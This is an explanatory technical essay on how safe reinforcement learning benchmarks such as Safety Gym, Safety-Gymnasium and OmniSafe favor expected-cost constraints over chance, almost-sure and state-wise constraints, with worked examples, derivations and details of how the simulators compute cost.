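# How safe reinforcement learning benchmarks favor expected-cost constraints over state-wise and almost-sure ones

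## Constrained reinforcement learning and the Safety Gym family of benchmarks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more of it. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain events, such as a robot arm hitting a worker. The standard tasks for comparing methods come from a single family. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. Its successor Safety-Gymnasium and a library of algorithms, OmniSafe, followed in 2023.

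One of these robots has to drive to a series of goals across a floor dotted with hazardous circles. An episode, meaning one run from start to reset, lasts 1,000 steps. In the usual set-up, each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, and the average total per episode must stay within a limit of 25. A robot that spends 20 steps of each episode inside a hazard therefore passes. So does a robot that avoids every hazard in nine episodes out of ten and spends 200 steps inside one in the tenth, because its average is also 20. Some algorithms control exactly this average, while others aim to prevent unsafe events outright, and the question is whether the benchmarks favor the first kind.

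### Rewards, costs and the constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting: for each state s of the world it gives a probability π(a|s) to each action a. At step t the agent is in state s_t, takes action a_t, receives reward r_t and moves to a new state. The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return,

J(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

where E stands for the average over episodes, which differ because both the policy and the surroundings involve chance. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. In their experiments Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, set it to 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

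Nobody can compute J(π) exactly for a walking robot, so many algorithms train a second neural network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the value V(s), the agent's expected return from state s onwards. The algorithm uses these estimates to calculate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behavior in that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

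Safety enters through a second signal. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an ordinary decision problem of this kind plus one or more cost functions, each of which attaches a number to every transition just as the reward does, and a limit d for each cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected cost J_C(π) in the same way as the return, with c_t in the place of r_t. The problem is then

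maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The agent's goal is to find the best policy in the feasible set, the policies that respect every limit. Linear programming finds this policy when the problem is small and its dynamics are known. A robot with continuous sensor readings instead needs a neural network trained on sampled experience.

The theory usually discounts costs, but the benchmark limit applies to the episodic cost, the plain sum over an episode. A robot that never leaves a hazard has an episodic cost of 1,000 but a discounted cost of only about 100 at γ = 0.99. A limit of 25 therefore allows unsafe behavior on 2.5% of steps if it applies to the episodic cost, and on roughly 25% if it applies to the discounted cost. Ray and colleagues use the undiscounted sum in their evaluation, and all mentions of the budget below refer to that sum.

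### The Lagrangian method, step by step

Ray and colleagues object to discouraging unsafe steps by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, because no formula gives the designer, before training, the penalty that will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Penalizing only the cost above the limit does not remove the difficulty. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constraint-sensitive policy optimization, points out that a smooth penalty of this kind, such as a quadratic one, typically matches the original constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. Large coefficients make the training signal noisier and can make the policy overly cautious.

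A Lagrangian method lets the training process find the penalty. It starts from the function

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes L when λ takes whatever value makes L smallest:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of L(π, λ)

This is equivalent to the constrained problem. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without bound, so no such policy can be the maximizer. If the policy is within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0 (or at any λ, when the cost equals d exactly), where it equals the return J(π).

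In practice the algorithm alternates between the two variables:

1. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and averages their returns and costs.
2. It holds λ fixed and moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises J − λJ_C. The term λd does not depend on the policy and drops out.
3. It holds the policy fixed and moves λ downhill on L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a downhill step of size η adds η(J_C − d). Since λ may not be negative, the update is

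λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

With d = 25 and η = 0.01, a batch with an average episode cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and a batch with an average of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The penalty for unsafe behavior therefore grows while the average is above d and shrinks while it is below. The update uses only the average, so if half of the episodes have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 50, the average is 25 and λ doesn't change.

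Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the convergence proofs need λ to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many constraint-violating versions during training before the penalty takes full effect. λ then often overshoots, and the cost falls below the limit and later rises back above it. The λ update responds only to accumulated error, and engineers know that controllers of this kind tend to oscillate.

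The PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues therefore adds a proportional term, which responds to the current gap between cost and limit, and a derivative term, which responds when the cost is rising:

λ = max(0, K_P · (gap) + K_I · (accumulated gap) + K_D · (latest rise in cost))

When K_P and K_D are zero, the PID controller reduces to the traditional Lagrangian method. In the Safety Gym experiments, the proportional term damped most of the oscillation, and the derivative term could prevent overshoot. The controller still responds to the difference between average cost and the cost limit d, so it reaches the same target more smoothly.

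Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the earlier algorithm of Achiam, Held and their co-authors, maximizes an estimate of the return at each update under two constraints, instead of slowly learning a multiplier. The estimated cost of the new policy must stay within d, and the average divergence between the old and new policies' action probabilities must stay within δ, which keeps the new policy in a "trust region" around the old one. The estimates need samples only from the current policy, and they match the true return and its gradient at that policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains in restating the method.

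Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound for this step. The expected discounted cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any one state. The bound is real but loose. For CPO in the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, Ji and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which makes the second term about 1,400 times ε. Costs of 0 or 1 cannot add up to more than 100 at that discount, so with d = 25 the bound is empty as soon as ε passes roughly 0.05. Even a tight version would limit expected cost, and a policy with a few disastrous episodes could satisfy it.

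### Why a sum is so convenient

All of these algorithms exploit one property of expected cost, which is that it adds up over steps in the same way as reward. The policy step above maximizes J − λJ_C, and because both parts are expected sums with the same discounting, they merge:

J(π) − λJ_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t (r_t − λc_t) ]

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. A state's value still equals the expected sum of the current penalized reward and γ times the next state's value, so any algorithm that can learn values for r can also learn them for r − λc.

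*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses this directly. It trains a single critic on the penalized reward by temporal-difference learning, the standard method of correcting each state's value estimate using the next state's. The discounted penalty only guides the policy, and λ is still updated from sampled values of the original constraint. Stooke and colleagues prefer separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change too fast for a single critic to track. This works for the same reason, since the combined value is V_reward − λV_cost and can be recomputed for a new λ without retraining either critic.

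Suppose instead that at most 5% of episodes may contain an unsafe step. Only the first unsafe step in an episode then counts, so a step's effect on the constraint depends on what happened earlier, which the robot's current position and speed do not record. The designer can add a record of past violations to the state or end the episode at the first violation, but either approach changes the problem before an ordinary critic can handle it. Expected-cost constraints therefore have a practical advantage even before benchmarks are considered.

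### The argument for separating safety from reward

Along with Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing harm while it is still learning. They stress that they are not recommending any specific algorithm. They argue that safety should be specified separately from the task, and that constraints are the natural way to specify it, since engineers already make systems safe by keeping them away from the circumstances that lead to harm.

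They have two main reasons. First, as described above, no formula links a safety level to a penalty, so a designer can state a limit in advance but has to find the matching penalty by training. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does nothing to ensure safety during training.

Ray and colleagues also answer a critique from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an agent to act as its user intends. The critique is that someone still has to write the cost function, so constraints merely move the risk of a bad specification from the reward to the cost. They reply that an agent can learn a cost function from human data by the same methods that already work for rewards, and they conjecture that a separate cost function transfers better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever product a robot is assembling, whereas the reward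 for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. The paper's experiments do not test this conjecture.

These are good reasons to keep two signals, but they don't justify averaging one of them. A designer can set a limit of "no more than one episode in a hundred with a collision", or a limit at every step, in advance just as easily as "no more than 25 unsafe steps on average". Ray and colleagues say that the CMDP framework extends to limits on the probability of a high total cost, the mean cost of the worst episodes, and the expected cost in each separate state.

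One further argument in the paper does lean towards a budget. The paper defends constraints over a general trade-off among several objectives by noting that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, below which further reductions make the system no safer in any useful sense. That is plausible for wear on a joint, but it fits less well with the example in the paper's abstract, where robots "should never cause injury to the humans while exploring".

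### Inside a Safety Gym environment

Each environment combines a robot, a task and a set of unsafe elements in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Point moves on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, so turning and driving straight both require coordination. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and must learn to walk before it can do its task.

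Safety Gym has three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a marked circle, and a new circle appears elsewhere as soon as the robot arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it pushes a box into a target area. The reward has a large component for completing a goal and a small one for progress towards it, which speeds up learning.

The unsafe elements differ in how they behave:

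- Hazards are circles on the floor with no physical substance. The robot incurs cost while it is inside one.
- Vases are small, light blocks that stand for fragile objects, and the robot should not touch or move them.
- Pillars are rigid obstacles that do not move.
- Buttons, in the Button task, incur cost when the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are moving objects, and the robot has to stay out of their way.

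By default, an unsafe interaction produces a cost of 1, and the cost is otherwise 0. Hazards do not slow the robot down, and Stooke and colleagues note that they often lie in the path to the goal. Driving straight through one is then a shortcut, so an algorithm that maximizes reward under a positive cost budget has an incentive to use some of that budget.

Each pair of robot and task has three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has no unsafe elements. Level 1 has some, such as the hazards in Goal, where there is also one vase that the robot can hit without penalty. Level 2 is much denser. This gives 27 environments, of which 18 have constraints and nine test whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. The robot senses its own motion and uses a coarse imitation of lidar to detect nearby objects by type.

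The simulator randomizes the layout at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues did this to stop agents from memorizing a path, so a policy has to generalize. It also makes some episodes harder than others, so the average cost combines easy and difficult layouts.

The software largely leaves the choice of constraint open. At each step it returns the reward, a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, and an aggregate cost. Ray and colleagues state that the environments do not fix the constraint function or the threshold. They leave the constraint function to the algorithm and the threshold to the human designer. Their experiments, however, do commit to an average. They combine all the costs into one and require its expected sum over 1,000 steps to stay within d = 25. They also measure safety during learning by the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number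 of steps. Users of the benchmark could have kept the environments and changed this protocol.

### Safety-Gymnasium, SafePO and OmniSafe

By 2023 Safety Gym was out of date because it depended on mujoco-py, a library that connects Python to the MuJoCo simulator and whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the environments as Safety-Gymnasium, which uses MuJoCo directly and installs with a single command. They kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots and added Racecar, which steers and accelerates like a real car, and Ant, which has four legs like Doggo.

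They also added tasks, including Circle, in which the robot earns reward for following a circular track, part of which lies beyond a boundary it must not cross. In the velocity tasks, simulated bodies such as a humanoid earn more reward for moving faster but incur a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit. Other environments use camera images as input or divide one robot's body among several agents. In a separate group of tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball while certain finger joints must stay within a narrowed range, for instance 10 degrees either way when the hardware allows 20.

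SafePO (Safe Policy Optimization), a library of 16 algorithms, accompanied the environments. It includes unconstrained algorithms for comparison, Lagrangian methods with and without PID control, CPO and several of its descendants, and multi-agent versions. Although the range of tasks had grown considerably, all the constrained algorithms in the published results still limit expected cumulative cost, with the limit set to 25 throughout.

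According to Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), OpenAI had not maintained the four algorithms it released alongside Safety Gym, and they ran on an obsolete version of TensorFlow. Their replacement, *OmniSafe*, is modular, trains in parallel processes, and covers a wider set of approaches, including algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, reuse old experience, plan with a learned model of the environment, or learn from a fixed dataset.

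Six of the 33 entries in the library's list of algorithms are under a heading for formulations other than the standard one. Two use early termination, two belong to Sauté, a method for almost-sure constraints (limits that must hold with probability one) that adds safety information to the state, and two belong to a related method, Simmer. According to Ji and colleagues, a user can convert an ordinary task to the Sauté form by replacing one component of the software, the adapter between environment and algorithm. Code for running an almost-sure method on the standard tasks has therefore been available since 2023.

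## What expected-cost, chance, almost-sure and state-wise constraints each require

OmniSafe's expected-cost methods and its almost-sure methods can both run with a budget of 25, but the number means something different in each. Three policies for a 1,000-step task, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, make the difference visible:

- Policy A spends exactly 25 steps of every episode inside a hazard.
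- Policy B avoids all hazards in 95% of episodes and spends 400 steps inside one in the other 5%, so its average is 20.
- Policy C never enters a hazard.

All three meet the usual benchmark limit. C is clearly the safest, but whether A is safer than B depends on the harm. If the cost stands for wear on a joint, a steady 25 may do no damage while an occasional 400 breaks it. If each unsafe step is a collision with a person, A hurts someone in every episode and B in one episode out of 20.

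### Seven constraints in two groups

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers seven constraints that researchers commonly add to the same objective, maximizing expected return. It divides them into those that take an expectation and those that must hold with probability one. It assumes that each step's cost c_t lies between 0 and 1, and several of the proofs below require non-negative costs.

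The expectation group starts with the expected cumulative constraint, which is the CMDP constraint that CPO and the Lagrangian methods use:

E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d

The state constraint counts visits to a set of unsafe states instead:

E[ Σ γ^t 1(s_t is unsafe) ] ≤ d

Here 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the expected cumulative constraint with a particular cost function.

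The joint chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state at all:

P( s_t is unsafe for at least one t ) ≤ α

A joint chance constraint is much stronger than a separate limit on each step. A robot with an independent 1% risk of violation at every step satisfies a 1% per-step limit, yet only about one in 23,000 of its 1,000-step episodes is free of violations. Wachi and his co-authors put the chance constraint in the expectation group. This is defensible because a probability is the expected value of a variable that is either 0 or 1, but that variable is not a sum over steps, so it cannot be merged with the reward.

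The last member of the group applies at every step, with a threshold that can change over time:

E[ c_t ] ≤ d_t for every t

A limit on the expected cost at each step is a state-wise constraint, but it still applies to an average. For example, it limits the mean cost at step 300 across many episodes, and any single episode may exceed that limit.

The second group replaces the average with a guarantee. The almost-sure cumulative constraint keeps every episode within the budget, except for a set of episodes with total probability zero:

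P( Σ γ^t c_t ≤ d ) = 1

The almost-sure instantaneous constraint applies one threshold w to every step:

P( c_t ≤ w ) = 1 for every t

With a cost of 0 or 1, any w below 1 rules out all unsafe steps, which makes this a hard constraint.

In the final version, the threshold w_t varies from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) introduced this version. The agent learns the threshold for a step only on reaching that step, so w_t may depend on what happened earlier in the episode.

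To guarantee safety at every step, an agent must look ahead. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, the states that satisfy every constraint now, from a policy's feasible set, the states from which that policy will keep satisfying them forever with probability one. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop in time is in the safe set until it hits the wall, but it has already left the feasible set. Wachi and colleagues (2023) therefore assume that the agent can trigger an emergency stop, which resets the episode, when it can't find an action it knows to be safe.

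All seven definitions describe a policy. Researchers decide separately whether the agent must also respect the constraint while it is learning. According to the survey by Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for cumulative constraints usually aim for safety after training has converged, while those for almost-sure instantaneous constraints typically try to guarantee safety during training too. Among the representative algorithms in the survey's table, all those implemented in a shared library such as OmniSafe address a cumulative constraint, either expected or almost-sure.

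### Scoring A, B and C

The following table applies the seven constraints to the three policies, without discounting. The chance constraint allows an unsafe step in 10% of episodes. The expected per-step limit is the budget divided evenly across steps, or 25/1,000 = 0.025.

| Constraint | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost at most 25 | pass (25) | pass (20) | pass (0) |
| Expected visits to unsafe states at most 25 | pass (25) | pass (20) | pass (0) |
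| Unsafe step in at most 10% of episodes | fail (100%) | pass (5%) | pass (0%) |
| Expected cost at most 0.025 at every step | depends on timing | depends on timing | pass |
| Almost surely, total cost at most 25 | pass | fail (400 in 5% of episodes) | pass |
| Almost surely, cost 0 at every step | fail | fail | pass |
| Almost surely, cost at most the unspent budget at every step | pass | fail | pass |

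Timing matters in the fourth row because the limit applies to the cost at each step, averaged across episodes. If A's unsafe steps are equally likely to fall anywhere in the episode, its expected cost is 0.025 at every step and it just passes, even though every episode contains a violation. If they always fall on steps 101 to 125, its expected cost at those steps is 1 and it fails. B passes with an expected cost of 0.02 at every step if its unsafe steps are evenly spread, but fails if its bad episodes always go wrong at the same steps, where its expected cost is 0.05.

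A satisfies the almost-sure budget but violates the chance constraint, and B does the opposite, so the constraints cannot be ranked on a single scale from lenient to strict. "Stricter than expected cost" could mean a limit on how bad any episode can get, which A respects, or a limit on how many episodes go wrong at all, which B respects. A designer could also limit the share of episodes that exceed the budget, which is 0% for A and 5% for B.

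The almost-sure budget implies the expected one, because if every episode costs at most 25, so does the average. The 10% chance constraint does not imply an average of at most 25, because a policy could spend all 1,000 steps of its bad episodes inside a hazard and average 100. A chance constraint guarantees that average only when α is 2.5% or less.

### From unsafe steps to the probability of a violation

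Going the other way, from an average to a probability, requires Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Then

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ Σ P(s_t is unsafe) = Σ E[ 1(s_t is unsafe) ] = E[N]

This holds for each episode, because an episode with a violation adds 1 to the count on the left and at least 1 to the count on the right, and an episode without one adds nothing to either.

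A policy that takes at most α unsafe steps in expectation therefore satisfies the chance constraint at level α. In the survey, Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because the expected-cost limit excludes some policies that satisfy the chance constraint.

At a budget of 25 the inequality merely shows that a probability is at most 25. Guaranteeing a 10% violation rate this way takes an average of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, which is 250 times smaller. It also rejects acceptable policies. B satisfies the 10% chance constraint with an average of 20, which is 200 times what the approximation allows. The size of the gap comes from the identity

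E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) · E[ N | N ≥ 1 ]

where the last factor is the average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that have any. For B it is 400. If the simulator ended every episode at the first unsafe step, this factor would be 1 and the expected cost would be exactly the probability of a violation.

With a zero budget, the expected, chance and almost-sure cumulative constraints all allow the same policies, as does a per-step threshold of zero. If E[N] = 0, the inequality gives P(N ≥ 1) = 0, so the policy is almost surely safe. The same holds for any non-negative cost. If an episode's total exceeded some ε > 0 with probability p, the expected total would be at least εp, which is zero only if p is zero. Conversely, a total that is almost surely zero has a mean of zero. Among the three examples, only C meets a zero budget.

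The argument fails if safe behavior can have a negative cost, because negative costs could then offset the costs of violations. It also applies to the true expected cost, not to an average measured over test episodes. A policy that violates the constraint in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of completing 100 test episodes without a violation.

The formulations are thus equivalent if a designer allows no unsafe steps. Otherwise, they differ in how they limit those steps.

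### The unspent budget

An almost-sure limit on a sum can be rewritten as a limit on each step. Let b_t be the budget that remains before step t. It starts at b_0 = d and changes by

b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t) / γ

Without discounting, b_t is simply d minus the cost so far. The total stays within d exactly when c_t ≤ b_t at every step.

To prove this, first suppose the episode ends within budget, so the final remainder is at least zero. Then the last step's cost was no larger than the budget available before it, and since costs are non-negative, that earlier budget was also at least zero. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives c_t ≤ b_t at every step. Conversely, if no step costs more than the remaining budget, the remainder never becomes negative, so the total cost is at most d.

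Policy A starts with a budget of 25, and each unsafe step reduces what is left by 1. Its 25th unsafe step costs 1 when 1 is left, which is allowed. In one of policy B's bad episodes, the 26th unsafe step costs 1 when nothing is left, which violates the constraint. Tracking the remaining budget this way explains why the fifth and seventh rows of the table agree. It also leads to one of the survey's theorems, that the almost-sure instantaneous constraint with a varying threshold includes both the fixed-threshold version and the almost-sure budget as special cases.

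Wachi and colleagues make a parallel claim about averages. They argue that an expected cumulative constraint can be transformed into an expected per-step one by taking expectations on both sides and setting the thresholds to

d_t = E_π[ b_t ]

The subscript π conflicts with the survey's definition of d_t as a fixed list of numbers, one for each step. The average remaining budget at step 500 depends on how much cost the policy has typically incurred by then, so each policy has its own thresholds.

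In general, no fixed list of per-step thresholds accepts exactly the same policies as a limit on total expected cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot can choose at every step whether to be in a hazard. One policy is unsafe on each of the first 25 steps and no others, and another is unsafe on each of the last 25 and no others. Both have an expected cost of 25. A list that accepts both must allow an expected cost of 1 on each of those 50 steps, so it also accepts a policy that is unsafe on all 50 and has twice the permitted cost. Tightening the list to exclude that policy would exclude at least one of the first two.

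If the thresholds may vary with the policy, the claim is correct but of little use. To check whether a policy meets its thresholds, an algorithm has to estimate the policy's expected cost up to each step, and by the end of the episode this is the same total that the original constraint limits. The agent can calculate an almost-sure threshold by counting its own unsafe steps, but an expected-cost threshold is an average over other episodes, so the agent can't calculate it from the current episode alone.

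The survey recommends per-step formulations as a promising direction, arguing that instantaneous constraints are easier to handle in theory and in practice. This is reasonable for the almost-sure version, but the expected version still requires the difficult estimate.

The earlier paper by Wachi and colleagues is more cautious and excludes ordinary expected-cost problems from its general formulation because those problems use a milder notion of safety. But it also includes expected visits to unsafe states, which is an expected-cost problem with a cost of 0 or 1. Its proof again uses thresholds that contain an expectation under the policy.

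### Why an almost-sure budget needs memory

The choice of constraint also affects what information a policy needs. A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone. Under an expected-cost constraint, no policy with access to the full history can achieve a better expected return within the limit than the best stationary policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is no longer true when the cost must stay within the budget with probability one.

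Their counterexample has one state and two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it is. Going right ends the episode. With a damage budget of 25, the best policy goes left 25 times and then right. A stationary policy cannot do this, because its probability of going left is the same on every visit. If that probability is any positive number p, the policy has probability p^26 of going left 26 times in a row and exceeding the budget, which violates the constraint. The only stationary policy that satisfies the constraint always goes right and earns nothing.

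Under an expected budget of 25, the optimal stationary policy goes left with probability 25/26. It earns 25 on average, the same as the counting policy, but its damage varies widely. About 4% of its episodes have no damage, 36% exceed 25 units, and 2% reach 100 or more. Castellano and colleagues plot this spread for several expected budgets against an almost-sure budget of 5, under which the counting policy has exactly 5 units of damage in every episode. In a second version, going left causes damage only 60% of the time, and the counting policy always earns at least 5.

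The remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state. A failure then occurs only when the agent suffers damage with no budget left, and the almost-sure budget becomes a requirement that the probability of failure be zero. Because failure is recorded as 0 or 1, this is the same as requiring zero expected failures. That is an expected-cost constraint, for which stationary policies are known to suffice, so the agent needs to track only the remaining budget alongside the original state, instead of its whole history.

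The survey defines a policy as a function of the current state. It rewrites the almost-sure budget as a per-step limit, which is valid for such policies, but the best solution to the left-right example is not one of them unless the state includes the remaining budget. Safety Gym's standard observations do not include the remaining budget, so a method for almost-sure budgets has to track it and add it to the state, as Sauté RL does.

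*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for a budget that must hold almost surely throughout the episode. When costs are non-negative, this is equivalent to a budget on the total cost, because the running total never falls. The paper shows that ordinary policies are inadequate, but that policies that depend on both the state and the accumulated cost suffice, and that standard reinforcement learning can solve the problem once the accumulated cost is added to the state.

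Castellano and colleagues also calculate how much budget an agent needs in order to act safely. The minimal budget k*(s, a) is the smallest amount that guarantees compliance when the agent takes action a in state s and behaves as safely as possible from then on. It satisfies

k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ 1(damage is possible on the way to s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is for the worst possible outcome, and the minimum is for the best response to it. In the left-right example, k* is 0 for going right. It is 1 for going left, because the agent takes one unit of damage and can then leave.

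Many functions satisfy this equation, because adding a constant to any solution gives another. Castellano's team therefore starts with zero everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side, which they prove converges to k*. The result identifies every stationary policy of the enlarged problem that satisfies the constraint, namely those that never choose an action whose minimal budget exceeds the budget they have left.

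The calculation needs to know only which transitions are possible, and how likely they are makes no difference. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, then

(1/μ) · log( 2|S|²|A| / δ )

samples of each state-action pair are enough to discover them all with probability 1 − δ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 1,400 samples per pair. Learning a nearly optimal policy also involves a desired accuracy and a discount factor, and the number of samples grows quickly with both. Finding out what is safe can therefore be easier than finding out what is best, which is an argument against treating strict constraints as inherently the harder problem.

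However, the result applies to a finite number of states, and a simulated robot has continuous positions and speeds. The worst-case maximum also gives a one-in-a-billion accident the same weight as a certain one. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/μ. If random disturbances can push the robot into a hazard from anywhere, however rarely, there may be no finite budget that is enough.

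Chance constraints need memory too. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that several recent papers supply it by enlarging the state.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) documents a further, less obvious problem. An optimizer that may fail in a fixed share of runs can improve its objective by failing deliberately. In the paper's simplest test environment, a controller minimizing operating cost averaged 16.4 on safe runs and about 1 on unsafe ones, so it was evidently using its permitted failures to lower its average cost by failing quickly. A revised objective, which counts performance only on runs that satisfy the constraint, raised the average cost of unsafe runs to 6.9 and left that of safe runs almost unchanged at 16.2. B's 400 unsafe steps are a similar case, because after the first one, staying in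 the hazard doesn't count further against the chance constraint.

### Probabilistic safety from a tightened average

So far the average looks like the weak option, but an expected-cost constraint can deliver a guarantee about individual episodes if its budget is small enough. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, start from the joint chance constraint and replace it, for an episode of T steps, with a requirement on the average step:

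(1/T) Σ P(s_t is safe) ≥ 1 − α/T

Multiplying by T limits the expected number of unsafe steps to at most α, so Boole's inequality applies again. For α = 10% and 1,000 steps, the average step must be safe with probability at least 99.99%. Every policy that achieves this keeps at least 90% of its episodes free of violations.

The constraint is now a sum, so the Lagrangian method from the previous section applies without changes to the critic or the policy update. Paternain and colleagues also prove that, with unrestricted policies, searching for a multiplier gives exactly the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly. With a neural network there is a gap, but it shrinks in proportion to the network's approximation error.

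The guarantee has three conditions. First, a safe enough policy must exist. To obtain a policy with a 10% violation rate, the theorem assumes that another policy violates the constraint in at most 0.01% of episodes. Second, the equality of optimal values requires Slater's condition, which means that some policy must stay strictly below the limit. This rules out a limit of zero, since no policy can have fewer than zero unsafe steps. Third, the convergence proof assumes that the reinforcement learning algorithm nearly maximizes the penalized reward for every value of the multiplier, and the paper acknowledges that gradient methods have no general guarantee of doing so.

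Discounting weakens the result considerably. Paternain and colleagues show that a discounted constraint guarantees safety only up to a chosen time. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee can cover all 1,000 steps at the 10% level only if some policy has a violation probability of about 4 in 100 million. The limit must be this tight because late steps have almost no weight in a discounted sum.

The later paper *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) argues for constraining the probability directly. It derives gradients for the chance constraint and proves that this constraint offers a better trade-off between return and safety than the cumulative one. This makes sense, since tightening the limit on average cost rules out policies that the designer would have accepted.

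*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* reports that, for tasks without a fixed end, constrained reinforcement learning methods either rely on Boole's inequality or assume that violations stop after a known time, and that solving the problem without conservative approximations remains an open challenge.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) test their algorithm on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Among the policy updates that keep an estimated constraint under control, the algorithm picks the one closest to the update that would most improve the reward. In theory it can use a chance constraint directly, but in their experiments the chance constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because labeling each episode only as safe or unsafe gives so little information. They trained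 with a tightened cumulative cost instead, and smoothed it to encourage the robot to stay away from the boundary.

They prove that this substitute implies the chance constraint exactly when γ = 1. With discounting, the guaranteed bound on the violation probability rises from α to α times a factor that depends on γ and the episode length. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes, that factor would be about 30 at γ = 0.99, which leaves no guarantee for α above roughly 3%. A tighter limit restores the exact guarantee but makes the policy more conservative. Mestres and colleagues state that the cumulative constraint is sufficient but not necessary for probabilistic safety.

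The researchers measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, over five training runs per method. On a squatting task, their algorithm was safer than both CPO and a Lagrangian method. It performed better than CPO and about as well as the Lagrangian method. An ordinary algorithm with a fixed safety penalty did about equally well, but only with a suitable penalty weight, which varied from task to task. The experiments did not meet some of the theorems' assumptions, including those on the number of episodes per update and the step size, and the guarantees were loose compared with the safety the robots achieved. The experiments are therefore evidence that a tightened average can work, but the proof does not cover the policies that ran on the robots.

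## How the benchmarks turn unsafe events into a cost signal

All seven constraints take the per-step cost c_t as given. In the benchmarks, software computes c_t from a physics simulation, and the training code then sums, averages and discounts it. These steps discard information about the original event, including some that methods for stricter constraints need.

Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* lists ten hazards and ten vases for the hardest level of the Goal task. For example, a robot at that level might drive into a hazard, knock aside a vase there, then drive out and reach its goal.

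### From contact to a 0 or a 1

The simulator tracks the exact positions and speeds of the robot and objects. *engine.py*, the source file that builds Safety Gym's environments, has separate cost settings for each kind of unsafe event. By default, a hazard has a radius of 0.3 meters and costs 1 for each step the robot spends inside. Touching a vase costs 1 per step, and a moving vase costs another 1 for each meter per second of its speed. On these settings alone, a vase moving at 2 meters per second while touching the robot would cost 3.

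The benchmark assigns a cost of only 1 because another setting, also on by default, reduces every cost to 0 or 1. The code ignores vase speeds below 0.0001 meters per second. Above that, a nudge and a hard knock receive the same cost per step, though the hard knock may receive a higher total cost if the vase slides for longer. Similarly, an agent at the edge of a hazard receives the same cost per step as one at its center.

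The velocity tasks also use a binary cost, although speed is continuous. Ji and colleagues calculate the body's speed as √(v_x² + v_y²) and assign a cost of 1 if it exceeds the limit. A humanoid running 1% over the limit therefore gets the same cost as one running at twice the limit, and one running just below the limit gets the same cost as one standing still.

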